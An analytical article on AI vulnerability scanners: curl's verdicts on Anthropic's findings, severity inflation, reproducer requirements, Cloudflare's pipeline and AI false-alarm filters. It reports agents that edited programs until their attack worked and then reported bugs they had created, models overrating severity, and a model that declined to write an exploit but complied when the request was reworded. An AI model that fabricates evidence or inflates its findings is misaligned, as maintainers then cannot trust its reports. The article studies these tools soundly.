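- 36 were just bugs;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
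- 1 was backwards.

In the last finding, the scanner flagged curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. Its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, so a team that applied AI fixes automatically would have made its software less safe.

### One batch, three precisions

How precise the scanner was depends on what the project wanted from it.

| A finding counts as correct if | May (5 findings) | November (45 findings) |
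|---|---|---|
| the defect exists | 2 (40%) | 41 (91%) |
| the defect has some security consequence | 1–2 (20–40%) | 5–41 (11–91%) |
| the defect is worth an advisory | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |

The middle row gives ranges because curl uses the same label for defects with no security consequence and defects whose consequence is too slight for a Low rating. If nine of the 36 "just bugs" in November had some slight consequence, the figure would be 14 out of 45, or 31%. Curl has also been raising its threshold for Low, so it might have accepted a few more of these bugs a year earlier.

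The outside firms' standard is closest to the first row. By that standard, the maintainers' 91% for November is close to the firms' 94.2%, even though nobody had reviewed the curl findings before they were sent. Most of the apparent conflict between 94% and 11% therefore comes from whether a finding must be a vulnerability, or only a bug, to count as correct. Stenberg concluded much the same, writing that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.

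The May result looks worse, but it covers only five findings, so one different verdict would change it by 20 percentage points. It also depends heavily on the definition used. The scan scored 20% by curl's definition. If a reviewer at an outside firm had counted the three documented behaviours as real bugs that the maintainer won't fix, as one might have, the scan would have scored 100% by Anthropic's definition.

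The November batch also gives a rare look at findings that a model rated Low or Medium, which the firms have mostly left for later. In May, 73% of Anthropic's candidates had such ratings. If the other findings with these ratings resemble curl's, most are real defects but few deserve an advisory. But curl is a single project that people have searched unusually hard, so the share that are vulnerabilities could well be higher elsewhere.

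### The same scanner found one of curl's worst flaws

CVE-2026-92392 is the high-severity flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported to curl on 15 September, several weeks before the project enrolled. Stenberg says Tong found it with OSS Scanner.

The flaw is a use-after-free, which means that the program goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. To exploit it, an attacker needs a victim who uploads data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. The attack then works like this:

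1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
2. Curl closes the transfer but by mistake keeps the memory address of its record of that transfer.
3. The application releases the record. As curl cleans up, it downloads more data from the server, and this can land in the memory where the record used to be.
4. Curl reads the server's data as if it were the old record, which includes the address of a function to run. The server can therefore choose what code runs on the victim's machine.

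An attack can work only if the upload is about the right size and the attacker predicts how the victim's computer will arrange its memory. The maintainers rated the flaw High rather than Critical because they think an attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

Three weeks before the report, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) quotes this remark in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* to promote a rival scanner, but the episode also shows that an empty result from one tool is weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain.

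Adding this flaw to the November batch would raise the share of vulnerabilities only from 5 in 45 (11%) to 6 in 46 (13%). But if a minor flaw is worth $1,000 and a serious one $20,000, as in the earlier examples, the total value of the findings would rise from $5,000 to $25,000. A maintainer who stopped reading a source's reports because nearly nine in ten did not warrant an advisory could miss most of the value in those reports.

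Treating every later report from the scanner as urgent because of one spectacular find would be just as wrong. Tong sent curl a single finding with a packaged environment in which the team could watch the attack happen, while the 45 came in bulk. Such differences can help maintainers judge each finding separately.

### Severity inflation

In the May figures, Mythos also overrated the severity of nearly a third of the valid findings it had labelled high or critical. Of the 1,752 findings with those labels, the reviewers agreed on only 1,094 (62.4%) and judged another 493 valid but less serious.

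Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical, including the 4,450 that nobody had assessed, and estimated that Mythos had already found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity in open-source code. If the unassessed findings turned out to be high or critical only half as often as the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,500.

Maintainers seem to be stricter than the firms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap may be even larger for findings in general. Maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so the comparison would mostly leave out bugs they thought too trivial for one. Garrity doesn't say how many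 findings the comparison covered.

But people disagree about severity even without AI. Curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) describes a flaw involving an HTTP/2 option and stresses how rarely programmers use it. The maintainers rated the flaw Low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 9.8 out of 10, or Critical, on CVSS, the standard numerical scale. Such scores reflect what an attacker could do when the conditions are right, and don't account for how few applications use the option.

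Some of the apparent inflation in Claude's severity ratings could therefore come from a different scale. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS details behind its ratings. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a rating differs from the maintainers' because the model misjudged how easily an attacker could reach the flaw or because it didn't consider how people use the software.

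Random disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. In curl's November batch, the maintainers lowered 41 of the 45 ratings, kept four and raised none.

An inflated severity rating can shorten the time a maintainer has before a flaw is made public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from January 2027 the company will aim to publish details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. This protects maintainers who reply, but an overloaded volunteer who never answers may get the shorter deadline because of a rating that nobody at the project has checked.

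### How well the criticism holds up

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called the programme's results a "staggering failure". Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists findings the company has reported or plans to report. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from its details. If anyone changed the details later, they would no longer match the code. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates.

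In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity found it odd that Anthropic's true positive rate had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% when far more findings were duplicates or withdrawn than fixed, but the two are consistent under Anthropic's definition because a duplicate is still a real bug. He also took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. That does happen, and in September he had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, but the duplicate count does not measure it.

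Duplicates can still distort a precision figure, depending on how people count them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,654 duplicates were among the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid. Merging each with the finding it repeats would remove it from both the valid and the reviewed findings, which would lower the rate only to 92.2%. Counting each as an error would lower the rate to 68.3%. The real effect is probably smaller, since many of the duplicates seem to have been among the reports that no firm had reviewed.

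In its notes on the November update, Anthropic reported that three totals had fallen since October: all reports sent, reports sent without outside review, and reports acknowledged by maintainers. They fell mainly because Anthropic had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated others. The correction provides little information about the 94.2%, but it does mean that Anthropic had sent some maintainers the same bug more than once and had overstated how many separate bugs it had reported.

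VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair, because most of the findings had not yet been reported to maintainers. The dashboard counts 629 patches, which is 12% of the 5,087 findings reported. Garrity correctly pointed out that the ledger and the dashboard show different numbers of fixes, as they also did in September. One possible reason is that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed in the ledger only after its details become public, often weeks after the patch.

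A low number of fixes mainly reflects how much time people have to write them, and an unfixed flaw may still be real. A patch also doesn't prove that a finding was a vulnerability. By 18 November curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in its batch, but at least 25 of those 30 were bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Anthropic's preferred measure would count all 30 as successes.

VulnCheck also argued that curl's early verdicts cast doubt on the 94.2%. The verdicts don't directly undermine that figure, because no outside firm had reviewed the curl findings and most of those curl rejected as vulnerabilities were real bugs. VulnCheck's claim that OSS Scanner shifts validation to maintainers is better supported, although this happens only when they ask for it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and likewise found that part of it holds and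 part rests on a misreading.

A more basic complaint is that outsiders have to take the error rate on trust. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic started the ledger in May and has since added thousands of entries, but a hash can prove only that a finding's details haven't changed, not that the finding is correct. Anthropic also has no reason to list the 367 findings that the firms rejected, so outsiders can't recalculate the 94.2%.

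Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret. It could still publish the firms' verdicts without naming the projects, or have two firms judge the same findings and report how often they disagree. Outsiders can check even less about the more than 10,000 high or critical flaws that its partners said in May they had found in their own software, because the ledger doesn't cover them.

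### What a published error rate has to state

Anthropic reported in its May update that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. Readers can't compare this rate with others because the update doesn't include the rate itself, the number of findings the team checked, or a definition of "false positive", which could mean a bug that doesn't exist or one that is harmless.

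The other figures in this section become comparable, or clearly not comparable, once three facts stand beside each of them.

| Figure | Who judged | Which sample | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | Outside firms engaged by Anthropic | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, severe ones first | A real bug, including duplicates and "won't fix" |
| 62.4% | The same firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical | A real flaw of high or critical severity |
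| 91% | Curl's maintainers | All 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch | A real defect |
| 11% | Curl's maintainers | The same 45 | A vulnerability rated Low or higher |

The sample also needs a date and a count of undecided cases. When VulnCheck looked at curl's November batch, 34 reports were public. The maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. Precision was 18% across all public reports and 24% across the decided ones, and it fell to 11% by the time the team had finished.

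Reported error rates also depend on whether anyone filtered the findings first. A company that discards 900 of a model's 1,000 candidate findings and then reports that 90 of the remaining 100 were real can truthfully claim 90% precision for its reports, but the model's own precision may have been as low as 9%. Maintainers who receive only the filtered reports can expect the 90% rate, while anyone who plans to run the model needs its unfiltered precision to estimate how much checking they will have to do.

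## Does requiring a working reproducer solve the problem?

A tool that must include a working reproducer with every report has to run the code, so it should not be able to report a fault that never happens. This requirement removes many invented flaws but few reports of real, harmless behaviour. Stenberg notes that all 45 findings in curl's November batch came with reproducers, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

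### How a tool tests its own findings

The details vary, but most such systems work in roughly this way:

1. An agent states a suspected flaw, including where it is, what goes wrong and who could cause it.
2. The agent builds an input or a short test that should trigger the fault.
3. It runs the program on that input in a sandbox, an isolated copy that can't affect anything outside, usually with sanitizers or other fault detectors switched on.
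4. If nothing happens, the agent studies the output, changes the input and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget.
5. A separate checker reruns the test and judges whether the result supports the claim.

Cashdollar and Lefton (2026), in *AI in Vulnerability Discovery*, describe an error that this process should catch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported a flaw in a Vivotek device's software and scored it 9.8 out of 10. The code put a value from the user into a system command, which is often dangerous. But the value was a whole number, so an attacker could not use it to add a command. Someone reading the code could easily overlook this, but an attempt to trigger the flaw would have failed.

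The separate checker is there because agents sometimes produce reproducers that don't demonstrate a real vulnerability. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited a program until their attack worked and then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests showing only that a function designed to run commands runs them.

### Cloudflare's pipeline

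Cloudflare built its system to scan its own software, and by June 2026 the system had covered 128 code repositories. Each searching agent looks for one type of attack in one part of the code. Before filing a finding, the agent must specify the attacker and the security boundary the attack crosses, and supply a proposed fix and a test that works on the unedited code.

An ordinary program then checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and the fix are valid code. After that, another agent tries to disprove the finding. This agent can't file findings of its own.

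The surviving findings go to a second system, which uses another company's model or at least a different one. It merges duplicates and checks Cloudflare's deployment records to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service. It also prepares the fix, and the test must fail before the fix is applied and pass afterward. A person reviews every fix before it is added to the code.

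| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the searching agents | 20,799 |
| Survived the first system's checks | about 12,057 |
| In the second system, including some from another tool | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low risk or filed against the wrong project | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

These figures show how much the pipeline discards, but not how often it is right. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 7,245 its engineers judged false, or how many real flaws were among the discarded candidates. It declines to claim a false negative rate and says repeated scans keep finding new bugs.

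Most of the findings that survive are not urgent either. For a typical project of about 30,000 lines, Cloudflare expects around 80 distinct bugs, about ten of them severe or exploitable. That is about one in eight, close to the one in nine that curl accepted, although the two organisations use different standards.

Cloudflare uses different models for searching and checking because a model that has misread some code may misread it again when it checks the finding. Suppose a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 false findings. A checker with the same weaknesses as the first model might accept 50, because the first model has already reported all 100 as real. This is a good reason to use two models, but Cloudflare has not published a comparison that shows how much using a different checker helps.

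The closest evidence concerns separate stages rather than separate models. Park and Yun compared AFuzz's four-stage version, which ends with an independent validator, with a single agent that checked its own work. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 and started from 100 old bug reports at each of three effort levels. In total, the four-stage version produced 16 true positives and 4 false positives, while the single agent produced 12 true positives and 2 false positives. These numbers are too small to show which was more precise, but there is no sign that a separate stage with the same model reduced false positives. The results also show that some false positives remain even when agents have to run code to support their claims.

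### FuzzingBrain V2

Cloudflare's agents mostly write their own tests. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines this kind of reasoning with fuzzing. Its agents read one function at a time and list "suspicious points", short descriptions of how the code might fail. The descriptions refer to branches and function calls instead of line numbers, which models often get wrong.

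A verifier then discards the points it is certain are false. For each remaining point, another agent writes code that generates test inputs. When an input doesn't crash the program, a fuzzer makes variations of it while the agent works on the next attempt. After 15 failures, the agent can also trace which functions ran and where the program left the intended path.

FuzzingBrain V2 reproduced 36 of 40 known flaws from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The contest's winner had found 29 of the 40, and Claude Code found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance on each flaw. The comparison with the winner is biased towards FuzzingBrain V2, because it used newer models and was told which harness and sanitizer could expose each flaw, while the contestants had to try all the combinations.

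Running code helped the system find flaws as well as confirm them. Without the tools that show what happens during a run, it found 28 flaws instead of 36, and only one of the 12 hardest instead of nine. An agent that can see where the program rejected its input can correct its theory of the flaw, so execution can reduce both false negatives and false positives.

The verifier saved a lot of work by letting through only 96 of about 1,030 distinct suspicious points, yet these included 35 of the 36 flaws that the system eventually reproduced. It wrongly rejected the other flaw, but the system still found it because it also fuzzes the code around rejected points.

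Failed attempts at a reproducer were often expensive in the test by Sheng and colleagues, who had designed the verifier to let doubtful points through on the principle that such failures are cheap. Successful searches cost $19 on average for a recent code change and $35 for a whole program, but more than half of the roughly $1,800 spent on all 40 flaws went to the four failures.

In real projects, the system found 41 new flaws across 19 programs. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 when the paper appeared. The paper's abstract instead gives a total of 29, all confirmed and fixed. "Confirmed" means that maintainers acknowledged the issue and were tracking it, which is a weaker standard than accepting it as a vulnerability. Seven of the 41 were null-pointer crashes and five were memory leaks. The curl project usually doesn't count either kind of bug as a vulnerability.

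The paper avoids this question by defining a vulnerability as a place in the code where some input causes a detectable crash on every run, which makes every finding with a reliable reproducer a true positive. A maintainer with a stricter definition still has to judge each finding.

### What a reproducer proves

A reproducer proves that a program behaves as claimed on a particular input, for a particular version, build and configuration. It doesn't prove that the behaviour is wrong, that an attacker could cause it or that anyone uses the program that way.

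A working reproducer doesn't prove that anyone is exposed to attack. Suppose a library crashes if an application turns on three rarely used options and then closes its connections in an unusual order. An AI agent writes a 30-line program that does this, and the library crashes every time. The bug is real, but the application's developer chooses the options, not the attacker, so if no application uses that combination, nobody is exposed.

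Models can produce such cases almost without limit. A library with only 50 on-off options has 19,600 ways to turn on exactly three of them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI tools will keep trying combinations of curl's many options and that the people running them are eager to call every small discrepancy a vulnerability.

A reproducer can also demonstrate correct behaviour, as with the backwards finding from curl's November batch. Some behaviour that looks dangerous is deliberate. For example, text from a server may contain codes that change how a terminal displays it. Anyone can reproduce this, but it is considered normal under curl's policy.

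A tool can avoid some of these disputes by reading the project's rules first. In *Not a Security Issue*, Nesbitt ran AI-assisted scanners on curl and found that they had read its disclosure policy and applied it, labelling a whole class of results as real bugs that were worth fixing but were not security issues. This is promising, but curl is one project with an unusually detailed policy, and many projects have written down much less about what they count as a vulnerability.

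To find out whether an attacker can reach a flaw, a tool needs information about how people use the code. In an earlier post, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Cloudflare reported that models gave better answers when asked separately whether code was buggy and whether an outsider could reach the bug. For a flaw in a shared library, Cloudflare's agents search each program that uses the library for a path from outside input to the flaw. An outside researcher can search public code this way, but not a company's private applications or settings.

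Even an excellent reproducer can leave severity uncertain. The packaged environment for reproducing curl's HTTP/2 flaw kept the pattern of memory use constant, but Stenberg explains that this pattern varies between Linux distributions, library versions and applications. The reproducer proved that an attacker could run code on a victim's machine, but it did not show how often the attack would succeed on other computers.

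### Which real flaws the requirement loses

Automatic confirmation works best for memory errors, because a sanitizer can detect them regardless of the program's purpose. With many other flaws, the program appears to run normally.

| Kind of flaw | Why it is hard to demonstrate automatically | Other evidence a reporter could give |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control error | The tool has to know who should be allowed to do what | The rule, and two test accounts that show one user breaking it |
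| Weak cryptography | The output looks normal, and breaking it may take a lot of computing | The weak algorithm or key, and the standard it fails to meet |
| Timing fault | The fault appears only when events happen in a rare order | The exact order of events, or a test with added delays |
| Flaw that needs special hardware | The tool doesn't have the device | A result from an emulator, or a careful trace through the code |

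An access-control error might let one customer open another's invoice. The server returns the page normally, as it would for the right customer, so a crash detector doesn't flag it. A test can catch the error only if the tool has been given the rule that invoices are private or has inferred it correctly. AFuzz can confirm some flaws that don't cause a crash because its agents can use JavaScript's detailed public specification to recognize wrong values and treat them as evidence, but most business software has no such specification.

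Timing faults are easy to miss even with the right test. If a fault occurs in one run out of 1,000, ten runs have a 1% chance of showing it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. FuzzingBrain V2's definition excludes these faults because it requires a crash on every run. The system also can't represent attacks that need several inputs in sequence, such as one request that corrupts the program's state and another that triggers the fault.

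Better equipment can recover some of these flaws. Park and Yun gave their agents versions of V8 built for nine types of processor, and at least six of the 40 bugs were in code for processors other than the kind in their servers. Without those versions, the agents could not have demonstrated most of the six. Cloudflare's agents can ask for missing tools or systems through a "wishlist", and had done so 25,472 times by June. One agent asked for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to complete its test. Not every request was about a reproducer, but the requests outnumbered the candidates the agents had produced.

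The model may also decline to write a reproducer. In one of Cloudflare's tests, Mythos Preview found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a demonstration attack. It gave a different answer when the same request was worded differently. A strict rule requiring a reproducer would have discarded real findings because of the wording of a request.

Nobody has measured how many real flaws such rules discard. FuzzingBrain V2's 90% recall doesn't measure this, because a sanitizer could detect all 40 flaws in its test.

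### What to do with a severe finding that has no reproducer

Cloudflare says it treats a finding without a working test as fake, but its actual pipeline is more sensible than that. It has a category for plausible findings that someone needs to reproduce by hand, and it can rerun a task once an engineer has supplied the missing equipment.

How much a failed attempt should count against a finding depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being real before anyone tries to reproduce it, and that a false finding never produces a convincing reproducer. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

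| Kind of flaw | Chance of reproducing it if it is real | Chance that it is real after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 90% | 4% |
| Access-control error | 20% | 26% |

The success rates are invented, but the contrast is likely to hold in practice. If a tool is good at triggering memory errors, its failure to trigger one is strong evidence against the finding, whereas its failure to demonstrate an access-control error is only weak evidence.

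Findings without reproducers also take longer to check. If checking one costs $1,000 instead of $300, and the other costs stay as in the earlier examples, the reporting threshold for a flaw worth $20,000 rises from 2.5% to 5.9%. The access-control finding is still well worth checking at that threshold, but the memory error no longer is. If the flaws were minor, neither would be worth checking.

A project can therefore require reproducers for minor flaws and for types that are easy to trigger, and keep a small separate queue for severe findings of other types. To prevent reporters from using that queue to avoid the requirement, the project could limit how many such findings each may have open. It could also ask them to trace the path from the attacker's input to the flaw, name the rule the code breaks, and list what they tried and why it failed. Maintainers should treat "the test needs a device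 we don't have" differently from "forty attempts produced no crash". They can skip the proof when the fix is quick and clearly harmless, such as a missing check that takes ten minutes to add.

### Who does the work when reproducers are cheap

A reproducer saves maintainers from having to confirm that a fault occurs, which used to take much of their time. It also gives them a test for the fix. Because it is code from a stranger, they still need to run it in isolation, and they need to check that it exercises the real program.

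Another reason the requirement used to deter weak reports is that writing a reproducer, as Stenberg recalls in *ignore the slop* (2026), was hard before models could do it. Reporters who spend two days on a reproducer will probably consider whether the flaw matters before sending it, but they may not if it takes only two minutes.

Suppose a bounty pays $500 for an accepted vulnerability, and a reporter who cares only about money has found odd behaviour that is certainly real. If making a reproducer costs $200 of work, it is worthwhile only if the project has more than a 40% chance of accepting the behaviour as a vulnerability. If a model can make one for $20, the break-even point falls to 4%. Findings with an 11% chance of acceptance, like those in curl's November batch, would then become worth the effort.

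Requiring a working reproducer still stops claims about faults that don't occur, because nobody can produce a genuine reproducer for those. It deters reports of trivial faults much less than it used to, because reproducers now take little effort to produce. Maintainers still have to decide whether the behaviour matters, and a reproducer does little to reduce that work.

Projects could move some of that work to reporters by asking them to demonstrate the failure in an existing application, in a configuration that people actually use, with only data an attacker could control. Most of the odd option combinations would not pass. Curl's HTTP/2 flaw would, because the project's own command-line tool can trigger it during an upload. But the rule would also exclude flaws that affect only private applications, which an outside researcher can't see and a maintainer may not know exist.

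## Can an AI filter remove false alarms without hiding real flaws?

Triage involves a lot of reading, and many teams now give part of it to a second AI system. This filter receives findings from a static analyzer, another AI or a bug bounty reporter. It reads each one with the surrounding code, then keeps it, ranks it against the others or suppresses it so that nobody sees it. A filter can raise precision, but it cannot raise recall because it only judges flaws that have already been reported.

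### Why a filter needs two scores

Suppose a static analyzer raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real flaws. A filter removes 94% of the false alarms and keeps 78% of the real flaws. It passes on 57 false alarms and 39 real flaws, so precision rises from 5% to about 41%, and reviewers have 96 alerts to read instead of 1,000. The filter also discards 11 real flaws, which are hard to notice because they make up only 1.2% of the 904 discarded alerts.

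Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high despite such losses. A filter that discarded all 1,000 alerts would be 95% accurate. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested filters on alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent. LineVul, an older machine-learning detector, was 76% accurate because it called every alarm false.

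Running filters in sequence can hide more real flaws than using one. If three filters each keep 90% of the real flaws they receive and their errors are independent, about 73% of the flaws get through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all three make the same mistakes, 90% get through, but the second and third filters probably remove few additional false alarms. A team could instead discard a finding only when all three filters reject it. With independent errors, this would lose 0.1% of the real flaws. But if each filter removes 80% of false alarms, about 49% of them would remain, compared with 0.8% when the filters run in sequence.

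Asking the same agent to look again may not help. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,247 network security alerts from a four-day attack scenario. Every existing approach they tried missed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts, and a second review in the same conversation introduced more errors than it corrected. The agents were also more likely to dismiss a real attack when a search returned no records. Network alerts differ from code findings, but an agent searching a repository can also mistake an empty result for evidence of safety.

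Grouping similar alerts saves checking time, but a single verdict on a whole group can discard a real flaw along with the false alarms. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a scanner that had merged 91 detections into about 30 alerts on two practice web applications. The best filter that judged whole alerts removed 43% of the false alarms, and the combined system reported 52% of the flaws. Judging each detection separately raised these figures to 48% and 62%, though part of the gain came from a better prompt.

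### What the best agent threw away

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested three agent frameworks, each with three AI models, on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs. Of these, 1,415 contain a planted vulnerability and 1,325 are harmless. Before filtering, 98.3% of the harmless programs triggered a false alarm from at least one of four static analyzers. The best combination, the SWE-agent framework running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%.

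The researchers then gave the same agent the vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314, or 22.25%. Its miss rate depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Share of real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
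| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

In the first four rows, the agent can trace the path of an attacker's text to the place where it does harm. Weak cryptography has no such path, and the only visible sign may be the name of an outdated algorithm. A trust boundary violation mixes outside data with data the program trusts, which does no harm until other code relies on it. The agent often dismissed such flaws as departures from best practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. The lack of a path can't fully explain this, because the published rates imply that the agent dismissed at most 18 of 218 programs with weak random numbers, which also have no such path.

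The last four types account for about 289 of the 314 misses. If a team had used the filter only on the other types, it would have lost about 25 real flaws, or 1.8%, but roughly a quarter of the harmless programs would have stayed flagged. This estimate is too optimistic because the types were chosen after the results were known.

The agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms among 50 alerts from real Java projects, but the setup that achieved this also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. The following results are for OpenHands, another of the frameworks, and exclude a few failed runs.

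| Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

These samples are small, and one researcher labelled nearly all the alerts. Still, the filter with the best result in the first column also hid the most flaws.

A third test, on 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, had a better result. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real ones. With a single prompt, the same model removed eight false alarms, even when it received all the files the agent had opened. The agent's advantage therefore came from working in steps, not just from seeing more code. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that a variable was never used, which a simple search can disprove.

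### Tencent's alarms

Du and colleagues used 433 alarms that Tencent's static analyzer had raised in the company's advertising software. Company reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. All the alarms were for null pointer dereferences, out-of-bounds array accesses, or divisions by zero.

The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold along the path from a bad value to the place where it would cause a fault. An AI model then works out whether all of them can be true in the same run. If they can't, the alarm is false. With four models, this method removed 94–98% of the false alarms. Recall, which Du and colleagues call high, ranged from 75% to 88%, so the filter lost 12–25% of the real bugs. The two models that removed the most false alarms also lost the most bugs. The researchers concede that companies expect recall of at least 90% and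 that some manual review is still necessary.

The AI methods took between 2.1 and 109.5 seconds per alarm, compared with 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The fastest, a simple prompt, removed only about half of the false alarms and discarded 38% of the real bugs. LLM4PFA took 13 to 58 seconds. People still have to check whatever the filter keeps, although Tencent's reviewers took about three minutes instead of ten when they had the AI's explanation.

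With Claude Opus 4, the model that filtered out the fewest real bugs, reviewers would have about 112 alarms to read instead of 433. At ten minutes per alarm, they would save about 54 hours but miss 13 real bugs, or roughly four hours saved per missed bug. If an hour of review costs $100, the filter is worthwhile only if a missed bug does less than about $400 of harm on average. That may be true of rare crashes in an advertising system, but not of vulnerabilities that let attackers in.

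The Tencent filter and the OWASP agent lost similar shares of the real flaws, but for different reasons. The OWASP programs are short and artificial, half of them are vulnerable, and some of their flaws have no path to trace. The agent had to decide what to read and what counted as a vulnerability. Tencent's alarms came from production code, about a quarter were real, and every one had a path that static analysis could help check. Those alarms were hard to judge because the code was complex. The ones that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditions. Du and colleagues also left out alarms with missing code or no settled verdict, which were probably among the hardest. A team with a different mix of flaws should expect a different loss rate from either filter.

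### Why dismissing a flaw takes more proof than confirming one

A tool can confirm a bug by finding one run in which the fault occurs, but to dismiss it, the tool has to rule out every such run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bug in an Android sound driver that an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both dismissed. The driver rejects any count above 16 before using it to fill an array of 16 items, but the check lets negative counts through. The count is a 64-bit number, and a suitable negative value becomes 17 when the code copies it into a 32-bit variable.

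The researchers built a filter called EVIDENT, in which the AI writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code. A static analyzer, not the AI, then tries to prove that the fault can't occur there. The AI might hide the bug by assuming that the count is always between 0 and 16, so EVIDENT requires such inputs to cover every value their type allows. It discards a warning only if the program passes several checks and the analyzer's proof succeeds.

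They compared it with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and an earlier AI filter called BugLens on 200 warnings about Android drivers. All the systems used GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71% |

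EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy but was the only filter that lost no real bugs. Telling Codex to be careful kept seven more real bugs and only one more false alarm, so the instruction is well worth adding. Even with it, Codex dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs. EVIDENT also has limits, since it suits memory and arithmetic faults for which the original detector supplies a path, and its checks don't prove that the small program preserves every dangerous run. Even a filter that loses 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of losing none of 40.

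A filter can also leave a report undecided. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the AI to cite the facts about the code behind each judgement, such as which object a function receives. Program analysis checks those facts, and if none of the AI's arguments survives, the verdict is "uncertain". On 187 reports, the system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. The same caution should apply when the filter itself fails. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of findings if the AI doesn't respond or returns an unreadable answer.

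### Elastic's triage agent

Bug bounty reports are harder to filter than a static analyzer's alerts because the filter also has to judge a stranger's claims about severity and decide whether the reported behaviour is a deliberate feature. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Its *Agents vs. agents* describes the system the company built to handle them.

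HackerOne's own AI screens each report first. If the report passes, an agent running Claude works through eight stages, including identifying a realistic attacker and checking whether that person already has equivalent access. A second agent analyzes the report independently before reading the first agent's analysis. If the report still looks promising, the system may try to reproduce the flaw on a disposable machine. A person makes the final decision. Processing a typical report costs about $2, while reviewing one manually takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes.

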